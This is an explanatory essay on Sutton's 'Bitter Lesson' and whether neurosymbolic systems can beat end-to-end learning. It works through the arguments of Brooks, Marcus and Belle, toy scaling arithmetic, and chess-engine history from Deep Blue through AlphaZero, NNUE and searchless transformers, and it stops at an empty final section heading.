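# The Bitter Lesson and Neurosymbolic AI: Can Systems with Hand-Built Symbolic Parts Outperform End-to-End Learning?

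## Sutton's argument and the case for symbolic components

Artificial intelligence has had two traditions for most of its history. In the symbolic tradition, people write facts and rules in a formal language and a program derives conclusions from them. In the neural-network tradition, people choose a network of adjustable numerical weights and a training procedure, and the network learns its behaviour from data. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay on his website, Richard Sutton (2019) argued that, in the long run, general methods that exploit growing computation far outperform systems into which people have built their own knowledge. Sutton, who works at the University of Alberta and won the 2024 Turing Award, is a founder of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial, error and reward.

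Neurosymbolic AI combines a trained neural network with one or more symbolic components, which manipulate explicit symbols by stated rules. Examples include logic programs, grammars, proof checkers and planners, which search for a sequence of actions that leads from a start state to a goal. An end-to-end learned model has no symbolic components, and a single trained network maps raw input to final output. Advocates of neurosymbolic systems say that symbolic components add reliability, efficiency and control over outputs that learning alone does not provide.

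### The essay of 2019

Sutton starts from the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He treats this fall as a generalisation of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Most researchers nonetheless work as though the computation available to them were constant. If it were, building in human knowledge of the domain would be almost the only way to improve a system. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it pull ahead.

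Sutton admits that building in human knowledge and making use of more computation "need not run counter to each other", but he gives three reasons why they do in practice. Time spent on one is time away from the other, people become attached to the approach they have invested in, and built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it less able to use more computation. The third reason matters most to his argument, because the other two concern researchers' habits. If hand-written knowledge only took up researchers' time, a rich laboratory could pay for the extra work and keep the benefit.

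Sutton draws four observations from seventy years of AI research. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems. Doing so always helps in the short term and satisfies the researcher, but in the long run it plateaus and even holds up further progress. The breakthrough then comes from an opposing approach that scales computation through search, which tries many possibilities and keeps the best, and learning, which adjusts a system to data or feedback. Sutton identifies these as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

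Sutton's evidence is a set of case histories. In chess and Go, programs that searched on a large scale beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game. In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition in which some entrants built in knowledge of words, phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as the output of a hidden sequence of states and estimate the probabilities from recordings. The statistical systems did much more computation, and they won. Statistical methods gradually came to dominate all of language processing, and deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, later relied on even less human knowledge and on very large training sets.

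In computer vision, early researchers searched images for edges, generalised cylinders (solid shapes swept along an axis), or SIFT features, a hand-designed description of small image patches. Deep networks replaced all of these. Sutton says these networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances". Convolution applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so the network doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Sutton's critics quickly noticed that people had built this into the networks.

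Sutton concludes from these cases that researchers should stop building in simple ways of thinking about such things as space, objects, other agents and symmetries, because the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down. He thinks they should build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture this complexity, since "we want AI agents that can discover like we can."

It is unclear how far a handful of successes can support a general rule, and Sutton does not treat the bitter lesson as a law. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether the lesson would survive the arrival of human-level AI. Sutton called it an "empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it need not apply to the next seventy years.

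### Human knowledge and symbols are different things

Sutton's 2019 essay does not use the word "symbolic." A chess program that searches a tree of legal moves works entirely by manipulating explicit symbols with exact rules, and Sutton counts such a program as a success for his argument. He objects to building in content that people have discovered. A general proof search, though symbolic, contains very little of that content, less than a neural network whose layers an engineer has arranged to suit one kind of image.

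Popular accounts tend to merge the two distinctions. *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a Scientific American article by Nicola Jones that first ran in Nature in November 2025, describes symbolic methods losing repeatedly to raw data and computing power. It gives the example of early chess programs losing to programs fed many games. According to Sutton, however, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 won by massive search, and learning did not play a big part.

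Sutton has since grouped symbolic methods with hand-built ones. Speaking to Patel, he contrasted general methods such as search and learning with "human-enabled systems like symbolic methods", and said that the general methods had "just totally won". In the Scientific American article, he said that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". His objection is to structure that people build by hand, so it would not apply to a symbolic part that nobody crafted manually. A learned model can now write its own rules or programs, which fits Sutton's demand that the search for good approximations should be done "by our methods, not by us".

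### When a head start runs out

Sutton's observations about the short and the long run are claims about how fast systems improve as computation grows, and a toy calculation with invented numbers makes them exact. Let *x* be the number of tenfold increases in computation since the start. A hand-built system begins 2 points ahead of a general method on some test and gains 0.5 points with each tenfold increase, while the general method gains 1 point with each.

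- Hand-built score: 2 + 0.5*x*
- General score: *x*

After a 100-fold increase (*x* = 2), the hand-built system still leads by 3 points to 2. The lines meet where 2 + 0.5*x* = *x*, which is at *x* = 4, a 10,000-fold increase, with both systems at 4 points. At any larger increase, the general method leads. If the hand-built system starts *d* points ahead and gains *h* points per tenfold increase, while the general method gains *g*, the lines meet at *x* = *d* / (*g* − *h*).

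Whether and when the general method overtakes the hand-built system depends on the difference *g* − *h*. If the hand-built system stops improving altogether, which is Sutton's plateau, a 100-fold increase is enough. If it gains 0.75 points per step, overtaking it takes a 100-million-fold increase. If it gains a full point, the lines are parallel and the general method never catches up. Advocates of neurosymbolic AI should hope for this last case, and it is quite possible. When the symbolic part sits beside a learned network that engineers can replace with a better one each year, the whole system may improve as fast as the network does. Sutton would reply that the added part complicates the system and so slows its improvement. Only measurement over several generations of models can settle who is right about a given system. Patel suggested a similar reading to Sutton, that human tuning works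 but scales far worse than computation, and Sutton agreed.

Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks computing trends, estimates that the computation used to train leading language models (networks trained to predict text) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, the 10,000-fold increase needed to erase a 2-point head start in the toy model would take ln 10,000 / ln 5, or about 5.7 years, with a range of 5.1 to 6.6 years across the confidence interval.

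Sutton's premise, however, was that computation becomes cheaper, and falling cost explains only part of this growth. Epoch AI estimates that training computation has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and attributes most of that growth to higher spending and less to better hardware. Epoch AI (2026) finds that AI chip performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a developer with a flat budget would wait 23 years for a 10,000-fold increase in computation.

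Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 reported that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that intermediate rate, the hand-built advantage would last 9.6 years. The fivefold growth may also slow. Longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. Developers would then have to add chips faster to maintain it. The same advantage might therefore last six years for a company whose budget keeps growing and more than twenty for a university department with a fixed budget.

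### Brooks on the total cost

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days of Sutton's essay. In *A Better Lesson* (2019), he argues that Sutton counts one kind of human ingenuity and leaves out the rest. Image-labelling networks succeed because people designed their front end to cope with objects that may appear anywhere in the frame. Making the network learn this as well would, he thinks, increase the computation needed for training by many orders of magnitude. People also choose the network's architecture and training regime. When someone proposes to fix a weakness with a larger training set, the human work moves into collecting and labelling the examples, which Brooks calls "sleight of hand".

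Brooks's example is a stop sign with pieces of tape on it, which one network trained for self-driving cars classified as a 45 mph speed-limit sign. No person would make that mistake, because people know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light, an ability called colour constancy. He argues that teaching a network colour constancy through millions of labels builds in human knowledge just as much as writing a colour-constancy stage by hand would.

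He also argues that large networks need budgets that only very large companies have. Chips were no longer improving at the old rate, he wrote, and some computer architects reported that the doubling time for computation on a single chip had gone from one year to twenty. A self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain needs 20. The lesson he draws from seventy years of research is that we should account for everything a solution requires, including human ingenuity, and for its carbon emissions.

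Seven years later, this part of Brooks's reply has held up unevenly. Epoch AI reports a 49% annual gain in the computation a dollar buys, which means it doubles roughly every 21 months. Brooks cited a different quantity, but this is hardly stagnation. He was right about the concentration of cost, since spending has driven most of the growth. His point about displaced ingenuity does not depend on chip prices, and it counts against the simple version of the bitter lesson, in which learning needs no human contribution. It counts less against the version about how much methods improve with more computation, because Sutton can grant that people designed convolution and still say that convolutional networks kept improving this way, whereas SIFT features did not.

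A reader's comment under Brooks's post suggests encoding knowledge so that it rules out incorrect solutions without ruling out correct ones, which is a useful test for telling the two kinds of contribution apart. The rules of chess pass, but a rule such as "always protect the queen" fails because the best move sometimes gives the queen away. The stronger the player, the more such a rule hurts.

### The case that learning is not enough

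Vaishak Belle and Gary Marcus make the fullest recent case for hybrid systems in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026). They concede that symbols alone did not work. Early researchers hoped to formalise common sense in logic, but they ran into three obstacles: nobody can write down everything there is to know about a real domain, few statements about the world are true without exception, and images and sound contain statistical patterns that logic handles badly.

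They then list six weaknesses of purely neural systems. Networks struggle to combine parts into hierarchical wholes and do not separate cause from correlation. They need a great deal of data. They offer no easy way to add expert knowledge. People cannot see why a network gave a certain answer. A network computes a probability distribution over possible outputs, so it may produce an output that breaks a constraint. Its performance also degrades when the world differs from its training data.

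Three of these weaknesses, namely poor structured reasoning, the need for large amounts of data and fragility outside the training distribution, are matters of degree, and a larger network might reduce any of them. Belle and Marcus support the complaint about reasoning with tests from 2022 to 2025 in which language models failed at planning and at executing long procedures exactly, but such findings go out of date as models improve. The complaint about constraints is stronger. More training can make forbidden outputs rarer, but a low error rate on past examples doesn't prove that the next output will be allowed. That proof has to come from outside the training process.

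Belle and Marcus conclude that neurosymbolic methods are probably necessary for progress but not sufficient. They acknowledge that the field has no common framework, that hybrid systems are more complex to build, and that formal methods may miss harms that nobody can quantify.

### Four ways to join a network to symbols

Belle and Marcus call neurosymbolic AI a "broad church", and researchers disagree about how to divide it into categories. Most systems follow one of four designs. These differ in whether the neural or the symbolic part controls the system and in when the symbolic part is used.

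In one design, a symbolic program controls the computation and calls a neural network when needed. DeepProbLog, a 2018 system, uses a probabilistic logic program in which some facts come from networks. Suppose the program must add two handwritten digits. A network examines the first image and assigns probability 0.9 to "3" and 0.1 to "8"; for the second image it assigns 0.8 to "5" and 0.2 to "6". The program contains the rule for addition, so it gives the total 8 a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the total 9 a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and so on. If the correct total is 8, training raises the probabilities of "3" and "5", although nobody has labelled either image. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, fits this design more loosely, since it searches through possible moves and uses a network to help select which ones to explore.

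In the reverse arrangement, the neural network controls the process and calls a symbolic tool. In PAL (Program-Aided Language), which Scientific American describes, a language model translates a question into Python code, the computer runs the code, and the model turns the result back into ordinary language. Logic-LM does the same with logical formulas and a solver. The calculation is exact, but the model may mistranslate the question. Marcus and Doug Lenat, founder of the common-sense database Cyc, once had the language model GPT-3 translate a question into Cyc's formal language. The question was about touching a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The output at first amazed the Cyc team, but they then found errors in it, including a statement that the date was touching the object.

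Logic can also enter during training and then disappear. Here the developer adds a term to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, which penalises outputs that break a rule. Take a network that gives the labels "car", "bus" and "bicycle" the independent probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, under the rule that exactly one label must be true. The probability that the rule holds is the sum of three cases:

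0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.488

The penalty is the negative logarithm of this, about 0.72, and it falls to zero as the network settles on one label. Other systems, such as logic tensor networks, use fuzzy truth values between 0 and 1 instead of probabilities. A related practice is to train a network on examples generated by a symbolic program, as DeepMind did for its geometry system AlphaGeometry.

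Belle and Marcus acknowledge that a network trained with rules in its loss may still not obey them. It may also obey them for the wrong reason. For example, if every training pair of digits adds up to 1, a network that reads each 0 as a 1 and each 1 as a 0 will get every total right.

Finally, a symbolic checker can inspect the network's output and reject whatever breaks the rules. In DeepMind's AlphaProof, a language model guides a search through formal proofs, and Lean, a language for writing proofs together with a program that verifies them, checks every step. A grammar can similarly block, at each step of generation, any text that would make the output ill-formed. Unlike a rule in the loss, a checker applies to every output the system releases, so the rule holds even if the network has learned it badly. But if the network is poor, the system finds few acceptable outputs or none.

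### Does a Python interpreter count?

Much of the argument since 2025 is about language models that can write and run code. If these systems count as neurosymbolic, neurosymbolic AI already has hundreds of millions of users, but otherwise its record consists of a few specialised programs.

Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, takes the inclusive view that a network calling a Python interpreter is a hybrid by definition, because the interpreter is a wholly symbolic program. He quotes the machine-learning researcher François Chollet, who called these "universally accepted definitions". Marcus presents the use of interpreters by OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 as a defeat for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who in 2018 compared hybrids to putting electricity into a petrol engine instead of building an electric car.

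He has evidence that the tools help. Researchers at Apple asked language models to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs, without writing code, and the models failed once there were eight rings. Another group allowed code and got much better results. In a chart shown at the launch of Grok 4, the versions with tools scored far higher than those without on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions.

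Marcus also reads the same chart as proof that scaling has reached diminishing returns, because the scores without tools flatten out to the right. That inference is weak because, as he notes, the horizontal axis has no clear units, so nobody can say how fast the scores should have risen. The comparison of scores with and without tools is better evidence, since it resembles an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes.

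Critics attacked the definition. In an online discussion titled *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, an anonymous commenter called the essay a surrender, arguing that if a Python interpreter is a win for Marcus's programme, the large AI companies have been winning for him since 2022. The remark is flippant, but a definition that includes nearly every strong system does make it hard to say what would count against the programme. Marcus counts AlphaGo as a neurosymbolic success, while Sutton told Patel that AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero were gratifying because simple general principles were "winning the day", and both descriptions are accurate.

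Marcus's later paper with Belle is more guarded. In a footnote, they call it a nuanced question whether a Python interpreter counts "in just the same way" as a SAT solver, and they don't answer it. A SAT solver determines whether any assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. When it finishes, its answer is certain. An interpreter only runs a program as written, and the program may be wrong. With either tool, the language model still has to translate the user's problem into formal terms, and neither tool can detect a mistranslation.

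For the bitter lesson, it matters more whether a component contains human knowledge of a particular domain. An interpreter and a SAT solver are both general, because neither contains anything people have discovered about geometry, kitchens or grammar, and the solver is a form of search. When a language model writes and runs its own program, the content comes from the model, even though people designed the programming language. Higher scores with Python are therefore evidence for hybrid systems in the broad sense, but not against Sutton. A planner with hand-written rules for one particular task would test his claim, because a person supplies the content.

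In his essay on o3 and Grok 4, Marcus writes that adding an interpreter to a language model has value, but he does not think it is enough. He wants much closer integration and explicit models of the world, and he suspects that keeping language models at the core may be a mistake.

### Where the two sides have moved

Sutton also has doubts about language models, for nearly opposite reasons. They are often cited as the triumph of his lesson. He told Patel that they do exploit massive computation, up to the limits of the text on the internet, but that they are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson. He argues that an agent acting in the world can predict what will happen, see what does happen, and correct itself. A language model, in his view, learns what a person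 would say, has no goal in the outside world, and does not change when something unexpected happens.

Patel answered that a language model might provide a scaffold for later learning from experience, and noted that models trained this way had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said it had always turned out badly in practice because people become locked into it. He also distinguished mathematics, where working out the consequences of assumptions is computation and resembles "standard planning", from the empirical world, which has to be learned. This distinction matters for symbolic components because, where the rules are complete and exact, as in a formal proof, writing them down does not impose anyone's rough picture of reality.

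Sutton now agrees with Brooks that human data is human knowledge in another form. Brooks concluded in 2019 that one might as well build some knowledge in directly, whereas Sutton concludes that one should remove the data too. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview about Oak Lab, which Sutton founded with his former student Javed, the two call synthetic training data "a big mistake", and Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. They argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent has to keep updating its approximations as it goes. They aim to build a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, the figure Brooks had quoted for the brain. This is still a research programme, and no result yet supports its central prediction.

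Patel suggested that once AI systems can do research, their number will grow with computation, and they could hand-craft millions of specialised solutions, a possibility neither camp had considered in 2019. In the toy model, crafted structure would then scale as well as anything else. Sutton was unpersuaded. He said AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo by dropping human knowledge and learning from experience, and asked why a system should bring in another agent's expertise. Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher who trained at MIT, hopes for something between the two positions. She told Scientific American that systems might eventually "invent their own symbolic representation", with concepts that people do not yet have.

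Mao's supervisor, the MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, thinks the quarrel is a distraction. "I'm a magpie," she said. "I'll do anything that makes my robots better." She says symbols help a system carry knowledge from one situation to another but lose accuracy wherever a rule has many exceptions. She cites Cyc as an example of the wrong place to use them. Lenat began it in 1984 to write common sense down as logic, and it now holds more than 25 million axioms, such as "people love their children", which isn't true of everyone. Kaelbling calls turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea", which is close to what Sutton would say.

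Researchers surveyed by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence leaned towards hybrid systems. Its panel report, AAAI (2025), draws on a survey of 475 people, two thirds of them academics. A little over half chose to answer the questions on reasoning. Of these, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques must make up at least 50% of any system with human-level reasoning, and 24.8% put the minimum at 75% or more. On a separate question, The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

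These numbers show what a self-selected group believed by early 2025, but they are poor evidence about the AI systems themselves. Nobody has defined what would make up half of a system's techniques or how to count them. Of those who answered, 79% said that reasoning was relevant to their own research. Only 37.4% of them considered guaranteed correctness a requirement for calling a process reasoning, so even those who believed in symbolic methods mostly did not value them for their guarantees. Dissenters include Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

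### Four separate questions

People who disagree about the bitter lesson are often answering different questions. One is which system scores best now. Researchers can answer it with an ablation, running the same model on the same test with and without the symbolic part. Marcus's comparison of Grok 4 with and without tools is one example. By Sutton's own account, systems with hand-built knowledge should usually win such comparisons, because that knowledge "always helps in the short term".

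Another question is which system scores best as computation grows, the only one the 2019 essay addresses. Researchers cannot answer it with a single ablation. They have to repeat the comparison with stronger learned models to see whether the symbolic part's contribution holds steady, shrinks or turns negative. If the contribution shrinks to nothing because both versions now score close to 100%, the test has become too easy to show much about how their scores change with computation.

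A third consideration is the resources a system needs, including training examples, electricity, money and the labour of the people who write the rules. A symbolic part that doesn't raise the best achievable score may still be worth having if it lets a small network do the work of a large one. Such savings can be short-lived. Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. But the price of computation in a data centre may not be the constraint for a battery-powered robot or a laboratory that can collect only a few hundred examples.

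The panel in AAAI's report distinguishes sound formal reasoning, whose conclusions must be true if the premises are, from the merely plausible reasoning of language models. Engineers already use sound reasoning to verify computer hardware, software and the safety of communications protocols. Sutton's essay does not address such guarantees. All of its evidence concerns performance, and improving a network's performance does not prove its outputs correct. However, a formal guarantee covers only the rules that someone wrote down. A checker can certify that a robot's plan never puts two objects in the same place, but the plan may still send the robot to the wrong room.

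## Chess engines: hand-written search with a learned evaluation

Chess is the first case in Sutton's essay, and advocates of hybrid systems cite it too. It suits the debate well because the rules are complete and exact, and two programs can play thousands of games against each other until the difference in strength is clear. Over thirty years, programmers have also replaced the parts of chess engines one at a time, sometimes with learned parts.

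### How an engine chooses a move

A move generator lists every legal move in a position. The search tries those moves, then the replies to them, and so on, building a tree of possible continuations. A position has about 30 legal moves on average, so the tree grows too fast for the engine to follow every line to the end of the game. Where the search stops, at positions called leaves, an evaluation function gives each position a number, which is higher the better the position is for the engine. The engine then works backwards from the leaves, assuming that it will choose the highest number on its own turns and that the opponent will choose the lowest.

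Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer as full minimax search but evaluates fewer leaf positions. Suppose the engine can play A or B, and the opponent has two replies to each.

- After A, the replies lead to positions worth 3 and 5.
- After B, the replies lead to positions worth 1 and 8.

The opponent would answer A with the reply worth 3, so A is worth 3. The engine then finds that the first reply to B is worth 1. The opponent can hold B to 1 or less, so B cannot be better than A, and the engine skips the 8. It has evaluated three leaves instead of four. If it had started with B, it would have needed all four, because B would be worth 1 and neither the 3 nor the 5 would rule out A. Looking at good moves first therefore saves a lot of work. With perfect ordering, 30 moves per position and a depth of six half-moves (three by each side), alpha-beta examines about 54,000 of the 729 million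 leaves.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes how the open-source engine Stockfish worked at that time. Its evaluation function was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, such as piece values, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. Before applying this sum, the engine played out any pending captures, because counting pieces halfway through an exchange gives a misleading total.

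Stockfish also used riskier shortcuts than alpha-beta. In null-move pruning, the engine searches a position as if one side had passed. If that side still stands very well, the engine assumes that a real move would be at least as good and abandons the line. This fails in zugzwang, where a player would be better off not moving. Other rules reduce the search depth for moves that come late in the engine's ordering. The reader who commented on Brooks's post wanted knowledge that excludes wrong answers and never right ones. Alpha-beta meets that standard, and null-move pruning usually does.

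### From Deep Blue to AlphaZero

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with the massive search that Sutton credits, but grandmasters had supplied the features in its evaluation function. Because Deep Blue combined a general method with hand-written chess knowledge, its victory is weak evidence on whether including that knowledge was a mistake. Early versions of Stockfish also combined search with a hand-written evaluation. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) notes that this approach was limited by the chess mastery of the people who designed the evaluation.

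DeepMind used a learned evaluation in Go before chess. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used neural networks to judge positions and suggest moves, and learned partly from human games. AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing itself. In 2017, DeepMind applied nearly the same algorithm to chess, shogi and Go under the name AlphaZero.

AlphaZero's network takes in a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. A different search, Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), uses both. It runs a series of simulations, each of which walks down the tree from the current position. At every step it takes the move with the highest value of

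*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the average result found so far after that move, *P* is the network's probability for it, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is how often the search has visited the position, and *c* is a constant.

Suppose the search has visited a position 100 times, trying move A 80 times and move B 20 times, and *c* is 1. With *P* = 0.7 and *Q* = 0.55, A scores 0.55 + 0.7 × 10 / 81, or about 0.64. With *P* = 0.3 and *Q* = 0.52, B scores 0.52 + 0.3 × 10 / 21, or about 0.66. Although A looks better so far, the next simulation tries B because the search has examined it much less. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates the game's result from there, and the search updates the averages along the path. In a match, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

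The search also teaches the network. AlphaZero plays against itself, and after each game training adjusts the network in two ways. The move probabilities shift towards the proportions in which the search tried the moves, and the estimate shifts towards the actual result. Leaving aside a small penalty on large weights, the loss for one position is

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*

where *z* is the result, *v* the estimate, *π* the search's proportions and *p* the network's probabilities. Because the search usually chooses better than the network's first guess, the network always has a stronger player to imitate. DeepMind later reused this scheme for mathematical proofs in AlphaProof.

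Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero to play chess with 5,000 of Google's TPU chips generating games and 64 newer ones updating the network. Training took nine hours and 44 million games, and AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish at one minute per move, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, scoring 64 points out of 100. On the Elo scale, a player rated *d* points above an opponent is expected to average 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, so that score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo.

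AlphaZero played on a machine with four TPUs and evaluated 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish 8 ran on 64 processor threads and evaluated 70 million. The hardware is too different to establish that the match gave both sides equal computation. Hand-written evaluation also still had room to improve. In January 2020, Stockfish's developers released version 11, which still used a hand-written evaluation, and rated it 150 Elo above the version that had lost to AlphaZero. Ratings from different tests do not add up exactly, but on these figures the old design had made up the whole deficit in about two years.

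The match is better evidence about how much human labour a strong engine needs than about which engine was stronger. AlphaZero had no opening book, no table of piece values and none of Stockfish's pruning rules. Its developers gave it the rules, an input format that matched the board's grid, a cap on the length of games, and the typical number of legal moves, which set how much randomness it used when exploring. The method was more general than the trained program. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

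### A small network inside the old search

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, soon matched Stockfish. In 2020 it beat Stockfish in the final of a Chess.com tournament, as Doggers reported in *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94*. The same year it lost to Stockfish by 53.5 to 46.5 in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), according to *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal*.

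Stockfish's developers then adopted the learned evaluation but kept their own search. There was reason to doubt that this would work. Alpha-beta passes the best or worst leaf value up the tree, so one large error by a network can decide the move, whereas MCTS averages many estimates and the errors tend to cancel. Silver and colleagues suggested this as a possible advantage of MCTS, and added that alpha-beta programs with neural networks had so far been unable to compete with programs that used faster, hand-written evaluations.

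A design from computer shogi called NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network) solved the speed problem. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced its addition to the engine in August 2020. Its inputs are simple facts such as "white knight on g1", and its large first layer adds up one list of weights for each fact that is true. Most moves change only a few facts, so the engine can update the previous sums. With 256 units in the layer and 30 pieces on the board, computing the layer from scratch takes 30 × 256 = 7,680 additions. When the knight goes from g1 to f3, the engine subtracts one list and adds another, which takes 512 operations. The remaining layers are small enough for an ordinary processor to compute quickly.

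The network still halved the engine's speed, to more than 50 million positions a second, as Copeland wrote in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*. The better evaluation of every leaf was worth the lost speed. With perfect move ordering and 30 moves per position, each extra half-move of depth multiplies the work of alpha-beta by about 5.5 (the square root of 30), so halving the speed reduces the search depth by less than half of one half-move.

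The same arithmetic explains how a small network can beat a large one. Searching a thousand times faster lets an engine look about four half-moves further ahead with alpha-beta alone, and further still with the riskier pruning rules. Many of the most important facts in chess, such as a piece about to be captured or a forced mate, show up in those extra moves. Because the search finds them, the small network only needs to judge the quieter positions that remain. A large network evaluates each position better, but that has to make up for all the positions its slower search never reaches.

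Stockfish 12, the first release with NNUE, was about 130 Elo stronger than version 11 (Doggers, *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*). This was an unusually large gain. In the Computer Chess Index (2026) ratings for the fastest time control, Stockfish gained 75 points in the two years from version 9 to version 11, then 168 points in under eight months with version 12. At the slowest time control, where more games end in draws, the gains were 43 and 90.

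The developers kept the hand-written evaluation for five more releases, hoping it would supply ideas for the network or the search, but it did not. They removed it in 2023, writing in the commit message that it took up about a quarter of the code and was probably the best of its class, but "has become unimportant for the engine's strength" (reproduced in *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux, compiled by Joost VandeVondele*, 2023). According to the project's documentation, quoted in the Lichess post *SF wiki exploration*, it was about 250 Elo weaker than the network. The first release without it, Stockfish 16.1, was up to 27 Elo stronger than its predecessor, although other changes contributed.

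Human knowledge stayed in the training data for longer. The first NNUE networks learned from the scores of Stockfish's own searches, which scored their final positions with the hand-written evaluation, so the networks indirectly learned people's judgement. The project later worked with Leela's developers, and for Stockfish 19, released in 2026, they rescored hundreds of billions of training positions with a strong Leela network, whose knowledge came from self-play. People still choose the network's input features, and in version 19 the developers cut redundant ones that described threats and added new ones for pairs of pawns.

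### Chess without any search

If learning could replace the evaluation, it might also replace the search. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024), a DeepMind paper earlier titled *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, tested this. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess. This produced 15.3 billion labels, each an estimated chance of winning, and took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, learned to predict the label from the position and the move. To play, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate, without searching the opponent's replies.

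It reached a rating of 2895 in blitz, a fast form of chess, against people on Lichess. Its rating against other programs there was 2299. Ruoss and colleagues also ran their own tournament, with 400 games between each pair of programs.

| Program | Search during play | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | No | 2259 |
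| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 |
| AlphaZero's value network alone | No | 1992 |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 |
| Leela's value network alone | No | 2418 |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per move | Yes | 2935 |

The largest transformer is rated 636 points below Stockfish, so it would be expected to score two or three points in 100 games against it. Doubling the transformer's size from 136 to 270 million parameters added 40 points. At that rate, it would need about 16 more doublings, to more than 10 trillion parameters, to match Stockfish, though this estimate is very rough because each rating has a margin of error of about 15 points. More scaling of this kind may never close the gap, because the network learns from Stockfish's 50-millisecond evaluations, and a player that used those evaluations directly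 was rated only 2711 in the same tournament.

In the table, search also helps a stronger network about as much as a weaker one. Adding 400 simulations to AlphaZero's network raised its rating by 478 points. Leela's network was 426 points stronger without search, and the same number of simulations added 440. The 38-point difference between these gains is about the size of the measurement error. If stronger learning made search unnecessary, the gain from search should have fallen much more.

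Even this program had some symbolic help. On Lichess, a hand-written check scored any move that would cause a draw by repetition as 50%, because the network receives only the current position. When the five best moves all had an estimated win probability above 99%, the program used Stockfish to confirm this and then played Stockfish's choice, since the network sometimes played aimlessly in won positions.

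The strongest searchless network is now Chessformer, the Leela project's transformer, according to *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026). Chessformer learned to imitate the output of MCTS. All the searchless networks the paper lists learned by imitating a stronger but slower teacher, so the teacher's computation happened before the game. The paper reports that fine-tuning Chessformer by self-play, without any search, raised its accuracy on 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. Fine-tuning it on puzzles alone produced the paper's largest gains on tactics but lowered its strength in actual games by about 260 Elo. Puzzle scores are therefore a poor guide to playing strength, which also explains how DeepMind's transformer could score within 0.2 percentage points of AlphaZero with search on puzzles and still be rated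 171 points lower.

Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" because their games against humans were limited to online blitz and one five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100. They also cite evidence that Leela's transformer networks have learned to look ahead internally to good later moves. A network without a search program may therefore do some search in its own layers, which would fit Sutton's preference for methods that discover such things themselves.

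### The engines and the language models in 2026

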